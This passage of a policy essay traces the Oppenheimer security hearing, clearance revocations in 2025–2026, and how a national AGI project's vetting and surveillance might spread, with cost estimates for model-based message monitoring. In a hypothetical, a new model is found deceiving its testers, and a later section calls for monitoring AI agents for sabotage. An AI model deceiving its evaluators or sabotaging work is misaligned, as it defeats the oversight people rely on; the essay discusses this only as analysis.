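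The Commission also didn't keep to the secrecy it expected of Oppenheimer's side. Gray promised more than thirty times that the Commission wouldn't take the initiative in publishing the testimony. When Garrison gave the charges and Oppenheimer's reply to the *New York Times* as the hearing began, Gray was annoyed for weeks. But in June the Commission published 992 pages of transcript without asking the witnesses. Harold Green, the Commission lawyer who drafted the charges, later wrote that a bug had picked up his lawyers saying publication would badly hurt Oppenheimer's image. Green thought Strauss published the transcript to pressure wavering commissioners. This is one former insider's explanation, and Green had come to regret his part in the case.

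The Commission maintained that Oppenheimer had a "just hearing", because he had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. That was more than many accused federal employees got. But he couldn't cross-examine the sources in the FBI's reports, and the board had read about as many pages of files as there were pages of testimony.

### Loyal, discreet and still a security risk

On May 27 the board voted two to one to recommend against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members considered him loyal, and the board wrote in its report that he had an unusual ability to keep secrets.

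These findings don't necessarily contradict each other. Under Eisenhower's 1953 order, a loyal person could still be a security risk, for instance by trusting the wrong friend. Edward Teller, a physicist who had pushed for the hydrogen bomb, made a similar distinction when he testified that he thought Oppenheimer was loyal but would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands.

Gray and Morgan gave four reasons for counting Oppenheimer as a security risk: disregard for security rules, susceptibility to influence, a lack of candor and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. On the fourth, they accepted that he hadn't openly opposed the program after Truman's decision or refused to cooperate. But they concluded that more enthusiasm from him would have given the program more vigor, and that this affected national security whatever his motives were. The problem with this reasoning is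 that almost any mistaken advice about weapons could affect national security. If that makes the adviser a security risk, a clearance depends on agreeing with the policy.

Evans dissented and pointed out that the Commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947 with most of the same information. The standards had changed since then, and even more since the war. Groves told the board that he wouldn't clear Oppenheimer under the current law as he understood it, though he had cleared him in 1943.

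After scientists protested that Oppenheimer was paying for his opinions, the argument against him changed.

| | Board majority, May 27 | Nichols, June 12 | Commission majority, June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | He was loyal | No "sinister motives" over the hydrogen bomb | Defects of character and bad associations were enough |
| Hydrogen bomb | His lack of enthusiasm affected security | Relevant only to whether he told the truth | His opinions didn't count against him |
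| Chevalier | He shouldn't have kept up the friendship | The 1943 story was probably true | He had lied either in 1943 or in 1954 |

Oppenheimer's lawyers first saw Nichols's recommendation after the case was over. The Commission had also refused to hear them in person, according to Commissioner Joseph Campbell's statement in the Atomic Energy Commission opinions. The lawyers could file a written brief by June 7, five days before Nichols submitted his new argument about the 1943 story. FAS reported that half of the brief dealt with the board's four reasons, but the Commission partly abandoned those reasons.

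The Commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer. The majority opinion gave six examples of dishonesty, including the Chevalier story and three cases in which he had given inconsistent accounts of what he knew about Communists. The majority also criticized him for seeing Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. They wrote that neither the Commission nor the board had given weight to his views in the 1949 debate, which is hard to reconcile with what the board wrote about his enthusiasm.

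Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, voted to restore the clearance. He thought the only real question for a security system was whether Oppenheimer would reveal secrets. Investigators had followed Oppenheimer, opened his mail and listened to his calls for much of eleven years without finding that he had revealed any. Smyth called the Chevalier episode reprehensible but didn't think one old, admitted lie outweighed that record.

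### What the 2022 order left undecided

On December 16, 2022, more than fifty years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the Commission's decision. She concluded that the Commission had broken its own rules and that the failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding".

Granholm's order did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance. In the Department of Energy press release *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she went further, describing bias in the process and saying that the evidence for his loyalty had grown. Her statement still doesn't settle the dispute, because the board had already found him loyal in 1954 and the charge that remained at the end was dishonesty.

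### Did he lose his clearance for his advice or his lies?

Many historians think Oppenheimer was punished for his policy advice and that Strauss's personal hostility made things worse. In 1949, Oppenheimer publicly mocked Strauss's fears about exporting radioactive isotopes. He later annoyed the Air Force by favoring smaller battlefield weapons and better air defenses over reliance on huge bombs, and he wanted the government to tell the public more about the arms race. When Eisenhower made Strauss chairman in mid-1953, months before Borden's letter, Strauss said he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program.

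Strauss's behavior in March 1954 also supports this reading. Oppenheimer's side proposed that the Commission restore the clearance and not consult him before it expired in June. That would have kept new secrets from him without a hearing. Strauss and Nichols refused, although Strauss was willing to help if Oppenheimer resigned. They seem to have wanted him to admit that he was unfit, or at least to do something that looked like an admission.

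Defenders of the decision can point out that Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers about a possible espionage attempt. Today's clearance guidelines also treat lying to investigators as a serious matter. Strauss's grudge alone can't easily explain the votes against Oppenheimer by Eugene Zuckert and Thomas Murray, two commissioners whom Truman had appointed. Murray wrote his own opinion, calling Oppenheimer disloyal because he hadn't obeyed the security rules.

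Both readings are probably partly right. A fair board could have denied Oppenheimer a clearance because of his lies, though Smyth's opinion shows that it could also have restored his clearance. But without Strauss and the fight over the hydrogen bomb, it seems unlikely that anyone would have reopened a ten-year-old story the government had known about when it cleared him in 1947.

Historians also dispute whether Oppenheimer had belonged to the Communist Party, which he always denied. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, in their biography *American Prometheus* (2005), describe him as a sympathizer and find no convincing evidence that he formally joined. John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, in *Spies* (2009), conclude that he belonged to the party until about the beginning of 1942. They rely partly on notes from Soviet intelligence files. The historian Gregg Herken found memoirs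 by people who remembered him in a secret party group at Berkeley.

Whether Oppenheimer had been a Communist Party member matters mostly for judging his honesty, since a former member would have been lying to the government for years. Membership wouldn't make him a spy. Haynes and his coauthors reject that accusation because the Soviet files describe failed attempts to recruit him. Both sides of the membership debate therefore agree that Borden was wrong to accuse him of spying.

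### The clearances revoked since 2025

Officials still use clearances against critics. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's cybersecurity agency and contradicted Trump by calling the 2020 election secure. Trump also ordered an investigation of Krebs and suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where he worked. Krebs's colleagues there had nothing to do with the election dispute, so the suspension penalized them for their association with him. Krebs left the company about a week later.

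Trump also targeted law firms. In February 2025 he told agencies to suspend the clearances of Covington & Burling lawyers who had helped Jack Smith, the prosecutor who brought two criminal cases against Trump, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). Orders against four other firms suspended lawyers' clearances but also restricted access to federal buildings and officials and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms (Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*).

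All four firms won in the lower court. By June 2025, every judge to consider one of these orders had permanently blocked it in full, as the judge in the last case noted (*Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, lost his clearance in March 2025 under a memorandum that also named 14 other people. Without a clearance, he couldn't see the classified material in some of his clients' cases. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* explains that on December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali blocked the government from applying the memorandum to Zaid. Without deciding whether Zaid was trustworthy, Ali found that the government had probably retaliated against him for his work, denied him any individual process and interfered with his clients'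 right to choose a lawyer.

The government appealed both the Zaid and law firm rulings. It argues that judges can't review clearance decisions at all, and a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, has made courts very reluctant to review them. At a hearing on the law firms in May 2026, a government lawyer said the president could revoke a clearance because of someone's race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that courts would have no authority to intervene (Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

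The appeals judges questioned whether the orders were a defensible use of the president's power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled by early December. The firms could win on access to buildings and still lose on clearances, because judges usually defer to the executive branch on who may see classified information.

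The revocations have continued. Trump revoked the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials in August 2025, and a year later the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026). Officials accused Kendall of disclosing sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump. He denies disclosing anything classified and plans to sue alongside others who lost clearances (Stassis, *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House*, 2026). If true, the accusation could be an ordinary reason to revoke a clearance, so his case may turn out differently from Zaid's.

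Oppenheimer received written charges, a four-week hearing and a published dissent. Strauss needed six months and extensive manipulation to get the result he wanted. The presidential memorandum that named Zaid had the same effect immediately. But Zaid got a judge to intervene within a year, which Oppenheimer never did.

### What could happen to a researcher who warns about an AGI project?

Suppose Wen, the hypothetical researcher with parents in Chengdu, gets her clearance and joins the AGI project. She finds signs that a new model is deceiving its testers, shares the results with colleagues and urges them to stop training it. Nichols accused Oppenheimer of much the same thing. In the letter of charges, he wrote that Oppenheimer had departed from his proper role as an adviser by having his committee's reports distributed at Los Alamos to turn senior staff against the hydrogen bomb.

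The project's managers could punish her for the warning without saying so. Her file would already contain details about her parents and friends, along with every answer she had given an investigator, and someone who looked hard enough could probably find an inconsistency. The managers might even believe that the inconsistency mattered. Facts that officials already knew about Oppenheimer became disqualifying after he made powerful enemies.

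Wen would also have more to lose than Oppenheimer did. Oppenheimer remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a prestigious private job that needed no clearance. If the government had combined all American AGI development into one project, Wen would have nowhere else in the country to do the same work. She also couldn't easily defend herself in public, because her evidence about the model would be secret.

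Other researchers would notice if a colleague lost clearance over their advice. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a board might later judge his enthusiasm. It's hard to know how many scientists kept quiet after 1954. Some prominent ones kept advising the government. James Killian, Isidor Rabi and Hans Bethe all testified for Oppenheimer and later served on Eisenhower's science advisory committee. Junior researchers, who have less of a reputation to protect them, might be more cautious, and in an AI lab they may be the people who run the tests.

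A project would sometimes have good reason to worry about dissenters. Theodore Hall gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union because he feared an American monopoly, and a researcher who thinks an AGI project could be catastrophic might feel justified in leaking its secrets. Smyth's test would help because it depends on whether the person is likely to reveal secrets, regardless of whether they support the program, though the judgment would still be difficult. But punishing people who raise concerns internally could make leaks more likely, since it removes the safer way to be heard.

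Companies can face similar pressure. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over how the military could use its models. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the blacklisting illegal, writing that an "empty invocation of national security" doesn't let officials punish critics (Ahmadi 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). A month later, in a separate suit, a divided appeals court found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the company's models from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). A researcher deciding whether to speak up therefore couldn't count on the courts to agree with her about what was retaliation.

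Private labs can also treat dissent as disloyalty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who advocates a government AGI project, said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI fired him after he warned its board about weak security. He also said a company lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal. OpenAI said the warnings hadn't led to his dismissal. The stated reason was a leak, which he disputed. He published the essays in *Situational Awareness* about two months after he was fired. If he had lost a clearance at a national project, he would probably have had to submit them to the government before publishing them.

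## Would an AGI project's security reach further than the atomic one's?

The Oppenheimer case shows what officials can do to an insider, but it doesn't show that security measures spread to outsiders. Postwar loyalty screening did reach millions of people with no connection to the bomb, though party politics explains much of that growth. Still, an AGI project would differ from the bomb project in ways that could help security measures spread more easily, even in a calmer political period.

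### How AI differs from the bomb

| | Atomic project | AGI project | Whose security would probably reach further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with relevant knowledge | A small field of nuclear physicists | A large worldwide field, mostly outside any project | AGI |
| Rare materials and remote sites | Uranium and plutonium from guarded factories | Advanced chips and a lot of electricity, but researchers live in ordinary cities | Unclear |
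| What was already public | Basic physics up to about 1940 | Most basic methods and many complete models | Unclear |
| Civilian use | None during the war | Very wide | AGI |
| Cost of watching someone | Wages for agents and censors | Mostly the price of running software | AGI |

The Manhattan Project was far bigger than the core team of a few hundred researchers that Aschenbrenner imagines. But most of its employees didn't know what they were making, and very few outsiders knew enough to tell them. In AI, where a single conference can draw more than ten thousand people, many people outside a national project could understand a stolen idea or come up with it themselves.

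Some of those people would attract suspicion because of their families. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*, which describes how a national project could work. They write that China uses people with family or financial ties to the mainland, including American citizens, as intelligence sources. That may be true of a few people, but millions of Americans have such ties, so a rule based on them could easily extend beyond the project's staff.

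The bomb was easier to control because building one required uranium-235 or plutonium. The US government published an outline of the project in August 1945, days after Hiroshima, but readers couldn't build a bomb without those materials. Training a leading AI model similarly requires a huge data center full of chips, which is hard to hide. A government that controls the chips has less need to watch everyone who understands the mathematics. But running a stolen model takes much less hardware than training one, and companies sell or rent out suitable chips all over the world.

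Los Alamos was also fenced off, whereas AI researchers in San Francisco live among outsiders. Harris and Harris say that anyone who knows the right people can use Silicon Valley gossip to anticipate the next advance in AI. To stop this, a security officer would have to look into researchers' roommates and parties. The project could instead move its researchers to an isolated site, as Aschenbrenner suggests. That would restrict the staff more but leave fewer outsiders to worry about.

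It's less clear how the amount of AI research that is already public would affect the reach of security. Officials might decide that there's little left to protect, or they might try harder to control whatever researchers haven't published yet.

Civilian use makes the biggest difference, because a security rule for a product also affects its customers. In June 2026, for example, a Commerce Department order on foreigners' access to two Anthropic models led Anthropic to cut off every user. One customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

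To obey the order without shutting the models down, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship. A rule meant to keep a dangerous capability from foreign spies would then have led a company to collect personal information from the public. That didn't happen, because the department revoked the order 18 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The wartime atomic project had no customers, so its security rules had no equally direct way to reach outsiders.

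### How many people are within three steps of the staff?

Contact chaining means starting with one person's communication records, finding everyone they were in touch with, and then doing the same for each of those people. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, gave an example in its 2014 report on the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. If every number has 75 new contacts, one starting number leads to 75 others, those lead to 5,625 more, and those lead to 421,875 more.

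The NSA started its searches from about 300 phone numbers in 2012. The board calculated that a year of searches at that rate could bring in the records of more than 120 million numbers. These records show who called whom and when, but not the content of the calls.

An AGI project might have 3,000 staff, and their contacts would overlap because researchers at one project call each other and share many friends and former colleagues. Multiplying the board's figures by 3,000 therefore counts many people more than once. It gives about 1.27 billion people at the third step, more than three times the population of the United States.

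The table shows what happens if overlap reduces the number of new people each person adds. The lower two rates are assumptions, since the real rate would depend on the staff.

| New people added by each person | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 225,000 | 16.9 million | 1.27 billion (impossible) |
| 25 | 75,000 | 1.9 million | 47 million |
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |

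The effect of overlap multiplies with each step, so cutting the rate by two-thirds divides the number of people found at the third step by 27. The rate would probably also fall from one step to the next, as fewer people remained to be found. Even so, 3,000 staff could plausibly lead to millions of people within three steps.

This is a count of people whose records a search could return, and an agency would investigate hardly any of them. Most security officers would have no reason to look beyond the first step. Starting the search from five suspects instead of the whole staff would divide every number in the table by 600. The staff of a secret project might agree to let the government examine their phone records, but those records also include the people they call, who haven't agreed to this.

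The history of the phone program is somewhat reassuring. President Obama limited searches to two steps in January 2014, and Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. The oversight board had found no case in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. But the program had run for years before Snowden's leak revealed it.

### What it costs to read 10,000 people's messages

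Collecting messages is useless if nobody has time to read them, and the price of reading them has fallen sharply. Suppose a security office wants to read everything that 10,000 people write and receive at work for a year. If each person's total is 100 messages a day, averaging 50 words each, over 250 working days, the office must read 250 million messages, or 12.5 billion words.

Someone who reads 200 words a minute would need about 1.04 million hours to read them. At 2,000 working hours a year, the office would have to hire about 520 readers. The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence detachment had 309 officers and agents in January 1945, for a project more than ten times as large.

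A language model charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The 12.5 billion words come to about 16.7 billion tokens. Suppose the model reads each person's messages one day at a time, with 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 200-token verdict for each day. It would then take in about 19.2 billion tokens and write 500 million. overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026) lists the prices of two OpenAI models on December 6, 2026, which give these costs:

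| | Human readers | GPT-6.2 Sol Pro | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 an hour (assumed) | $2.00 per million tokens read, $10.00 per million written | $0.03 per million tokens read, $0.13 per million written |
| Total for the year | $52 million | About $43,000 | About $640 |
| Per person | $5,200 | $4.30 | 6 cents |

Sol Pro might reason at length about each day's messages before giving a verdict, which would raise the cost. Even if it wrote ten times as much, the total would be less than $90,000. The cheaper model is much weaker, but anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, which would suit a project sealed off from the internet.

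At these prices, reading the messages of all 340 million Americans would cost about $1.5 billion a year with Sol Pro and $22 million with the small model, so money would hardly limit such a program. The government would still need to get the messages. It already has those on a project's own network, but it would generally need court orders to get others, and many private messages are encrypted so that even the company carrying them can't read them.

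Someone also has to check the model's alarms. If it wrongly flags one day in every 1,000, the 10,000 employees would produce 2,500 false alarms a year. At two hours each, two or three analysts could handle them. The whole population would produce 85 million, enough work for 85,000 analysts. An agency might let software investigate the alarms as well, or leave them unchecked in people's files. Leaving them unchecked would cost little, but it could do a lot of harm if an official later treated one as a finding.

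### Secret programs that stayed contained

Cheap surveillance makes spread possible, but several secret programs have kept strict personnel security for decades without setting off a general loyalty program.

The Air Force started flying the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and didn't acknowledge it until November 1988. Thousands of people built, flew and maintained it, and it operated from a remote base in Nevada. Thomas Cavanagh, a Northrop engineer who worked on stealth technology, tried to sell secrets to the Soviets in 1984. Other spy cases followed in 1985, and the defense secretary responded partly by ordering a 10% cut in the number of people with clearances, the opposite of what happened after 1945.

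After a 1999 spy scare at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, the Energy Department expanded polygraph testing of laboratory and department staff, but later cut most of it back. The testing was never extended to physicists in general.

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, is a more complicated case. The NSA polygraphs its own staff and monitors them closely. It has never tried to screen the public's loyalty, but it has spied on the public. From 1945 to 1975, the Army and later the NSA got copies of international telegrams from American telegraph companies, continuing an arrangement that began with wartime censorship. The NSA's later phone records program was much larger. Neither program grew out of vetting the agency's employees, so surveillance can expand for other reasons even when personnel security stays limited to staff.

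These cases are decent evidence that a secret program doesn't have to produce a loyalty program. They are weaker evidence about AI, because stealth aircraft and nuclear weapons have few civilian uses and depend on specialized factories. Most of the cases also date from after courts and Congress had limited the earlier loyalty programs. The China Initiative shows that prosecutors can pursue university researchers doing unclassified work even without a loyalty board.

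### AI could reduce the number of people with secrets

If AI does more of the research, a project could employ fewer people and have fewer to watch. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing as much as half of their lab's code by February 2025. They expected the share to reach 75% by the end of that year, though writing code is only part of research.

As a generous example, suppose 1,000 researchers at a lab know important secrets, agents take over half of all the work, and the lab does no extra research. The lab would then need only 500 of those researchers. If one researcher in 1,000 would steal for a rival, the chance of having at least one thief would fall from 63% to 39%. The contact chains would also shrink by about half.

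Labs will more likely use the agents to do more research with the same people. Those people might also know more than they do now, since someone who supervises agents across several projects could learn secrets that stricter compartments would once have kept from them.

AI agents also need monitoring because, as Martin and Mercer argue, an AI system can betray trust much as a human insider can. An agent has no relatives to investigate, but monitoring it still affects researchers' privacy because its records include everything they asked it to do. A project that checks its agents for sabotage would therefore collect a detailed account of what each researcher was thinking about, even if no one intended to.

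### What the government did in late 2026

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026. In the announcement, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he tasked the group with coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that he had not said what powers it would have. The group isn't a national AGI project, and its name doesn't mean the government is building a superintelligence, because agencies now have to say "Super Intelligence" where they used to say "Artificial Intelligence".

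Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names four of the task force's leaders, including Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. Their offices set much of federal vetting policy. The task force could therefore easily take up the vetting of AI researchers, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

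Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on September 29 that shows even less sign of personnel security spreading. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. These layers apply to models and companies, and none requires background checks on employees. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

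The request about cryptography is closer to what critics of a national project fear. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the government. In early December, news reports said the NSA had asked both companies to pause such research.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, adds that Google had also paused. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms that the administration asked for a pause but says it's unclear whether every company agreed. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced no pause, which leaves the question open. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish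 their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They also cited a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

A pause limits what people may study, which is different from watching them. The proposals that reportedly came with it matter more here. According to the two sources, the NSA is considering three:

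- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

The clearance requirement would clearly extend the reach of government security. The government often requires clearances for private employees working on its contracts but, according to Geo News, has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. A mathematician at an AI company could have to complete the questionnaire and interviews to continue research she started on her own. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

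These are only proposals so far. Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. Clearances for a few dozen people who know how to break common encryption would look like ordinary protection of a dangerous secret, but a rule for everyone who uses AI to study cryptography would be far broader.

Some people dispute whether the government should be involved at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such research happens and "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, replied that foreign companies would do whatever research Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Soghoian's objection seems strong against a lasting ban. It's less persuasive against a short delay that gives companies time to replace weak encryption,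 although one source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. The oversight applies to products, and there's no public evidence that it involves investigating the people who build them. But secrecy would make it harder to notice if it extended to them. The public also can't tell from the presidential memo offering labs help with vetting which employees would be checked.

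### Could AI research be secret from the moment it exists?

Officials have to extend security to people outside a project if the law treats outsiders' discoveries as government secrets. The Restricted Data category, created in 1946, does this for nuclear weapons information, whoever creates it. A similar rule for AI would cover a graduate student who discovered a better training method at home.

Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that the existing law could well apply already to AI models where they involve nuclear weapons information. For instance, if a private company's model worked out part of a bomb design, the answer could be secret as soon as it appeared on the screen. That would affect companies that test their models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, but it wouldn't make AI research itself secret.

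*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and cites Restricted Data as a precedent. Its draft treaty would create an office to sort restricted AI research into controlled and prohibited kinds and answer researchers' questions about the boundary. The office would have a lot of work, because AI research is harder to sort than a fairly clear category like "producing fissionable material." A faster way to multiply matrices, for example, could help a weather forecaster as much as an AGI project.

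American courts have never settled whether the government can classify private people's ideas. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over a planned article on how hydrogen bombs work, and a judge blocked publication. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. A similar rule for AI would be harder to defend in court, because it would restrict far more speech and AI's danger is less obvious than a hydrogen bomb's.

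Cryptography is probably a better guide than the bomb because, like AI, it is mathematics with many civilian uses. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption invention secret, and withdrew the order after protests. Two years later the House Committee on Government Operations examined public cryptography, Restricted Data and secrecy orders on inventions in a single report. In the 1990s officials tried to limit the use and export of strong encryption and eventually gave up. They had legal power and a serious security reason, but encryption was already too useful and too widely known to restrict.

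The 1951 law behind Davida's order still exists, and more than 5,000 secrecy orders on inventions have been in force in recent years. Enforcing the law requires almost no surveillance, because inventors send their ideas to the patent office themselves. AI labs, however, usually keep their best methods as trade secrets and have no reason to send them to anyone.

Export controls would be quicker to use, as the June order showed. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had previously told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power. Export controls also deal with foreign access, so they wouldn't stop an American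 from telling another American about a new training method.

A Restricted Data rule could probably work for the few companies that train the largest models. The government knows who they are, and they depend on chips and electricity that it can control. They also have reasons to keep good relations with it. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law, and the companies could challenge it.

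Applying the rule to everyone else would require finding out what they are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check that researchers obey limits on dangerous work. Its options include using automated classifiers to help review their work, making them work in secure rooms without personal devices, and putting monitoring software on their work computers. These are measures from a classified project, and some of the researchers might never have worked on one. Because the purpose would be to prevent dangerous AI, a government could end up monitoring researchers this way even if it never started its own AGI project.

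## Could safeguards contain it, and would the alternatives need less surveillance?

American law already limits personnel security, and most of those limits would apply to a national AGI project. They mainly restrict which jobs the government can screen people for and what procedures it has to follow. Judges have rarely been willing to decide whether an official was right to call a particular person a security risk.

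### Six Supreme Court cases

Kendrick Cole inspected food and drugs for the federal government in New York. In November 1953 officials suspended him, alleging that he was close to Communists and had given money to a subversive group. His department later fired him under the 1950 law that let sensitive agencies dismiss people without an outside appeal. Eisenhower had extended that law to the whole government.

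In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court ruled that Cole's firing was illegal. Congress had meant "national security" to cover only work directly concerned with the country's safety, and nobody had determined that Cole did that kind of work. The justices reasoned that if every government job counted, agencies could use the same power against employees who were merely inefficient. The government could still fire disloyal people from ordinary jobs, but only through its ordinary procedures.

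William Greene, the engineer who became a draftsman after losing his clearance, had already won his case at a hearing in 1952. The government called no witnesses, and the board relied on confidential reports. It had apparently never met the people quoted in them or the investigators who wrote them. Greene explained that the suspicious acquaintances were his ex-wife's friends, and the board let him return to secret work. In April 1953 the Navy secretary barred him again without a hearing.

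In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that the Pentagon couldn't take away someone's job without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers, unless the president or Congress had explicitly authorized such a procedure. The justices didn't decide whether the Constitution would allow it even with authorization. Eisenhower responded with his 1960 rules for defense workers.

Eugene Robel was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and was openly a member of the Communist Party. A 1950 law made it a crime for party members to work at a "defense facility", and in 1962 the defense secretary designated the shipyard as one. Robel had worked there for more than ten years, apparently without incident, but he now faced up to five years in prison.

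In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on Communist Party members working in defense facilities. The ban violated the First Amendment right of association because it covered inactive members, members who disagreed with the party's illegal aims and people in jobs that weren't sensitive. But the Court accepted that the government can keep its secrets from people who would use them to do harm, and it didn't rule on the screening of contractors' staff, which wasn't part of the case. The ruling therefore protects a machinist more than a researcher who can read the model weights.

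Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he hadn't disclosed, and past drinking problems. It then fired him before its own appeals board had ruled. Egan took his case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the right steps, but not whether Egan was a risk. The justices said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that officials can refuse one for reasons unrelated to conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. Wen, the hypothetical researcher with parents in Chengdu, could be refused a clearance for that reason.

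The Egan case was about the powers of one board, but lower courts have taken it much further. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied it to an accounting technician and a commissary worker whose Pentagon jobs were labeled sensitive but involved no classified information. The judges thought that even a military grocery store's stock might reveal something about troop movements. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2013) presented the issue to the Supreme Court as whether Egan also barred the board from reviewing decisions about sensitive jobs. The Court declined to hear the case. An agency can therefore call more of its jobs sensitive to avoid much of the scrutiny that *Cole v. Young* promised.

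*Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months after *Egan*, left constitutional claims as employees' one way into court. The CIA had fired a technician after he told a security officer that he was gay, although he had passed a polygraph about whether he had disclosed secrets. The Supreme Court held that judges couldn't review the director's opinion that firing him was in the country's interest, but could still hear his claim that the CIA had violated the Constitution, because Congress hadn't clearly ruled that out. People who lost their clearances in 2025 have also relied on constitutional claims.

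The plaintiffs in the sixth case were 28 contract workers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who handled no secrets and had never gone through a government background check. Proskauer's *NASA v. Nelson* (2011) traces the new requirement for checks to a 2004 presidential order, which followed a 9/11 Commission recommendation. Anyone who refused would lose access to the laboratory and could lose their job. The government asked about treatment for drug problems and sent former employers and references open-ended questions.

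The Court upheld the checks 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson*. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some personal information, and found the questions reasonable for an employer to ask. So a counterterrorism policy led to background checks on space scientists, and a constitutional challenge did not stop them.

Cole and Greene won because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized what officials did to them, so a new law or order could undo much of what they won. Robel's victory rested on the Constitution and would be harder to reverse. If Congress declared every job in an AGI project sensitive, *Cole v. Young* would do little to protect the project's staff, though it would still make it harder to fire an Education Department clerk on the same grounds.

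### Vetting files and intercepted messages

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how federal agencies handle files on individuals. An agency is supposed to keep only what it needs for a lawful purpose. It generally can't record how someone exercises their First Amendment rights unless a statute allows it, the person agrees, or the record is part of a law enforcement investigation. People can ask to see and correct their files. The justices in the NASA case relied partly on this law, as EPIC's *NASA v. Nelson* explains.

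The act has large exceptions. An agency can share a file for a "routine use", which it creates by publishing a notice, and it can hide confidential sources from people who ask to see their clearance files. The act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so Wen could ask for a correction but her mother couldn't. It generally covers only records that an agency looks up by name or number, so if software searched everyone's messages by topic, the results might not be covered.

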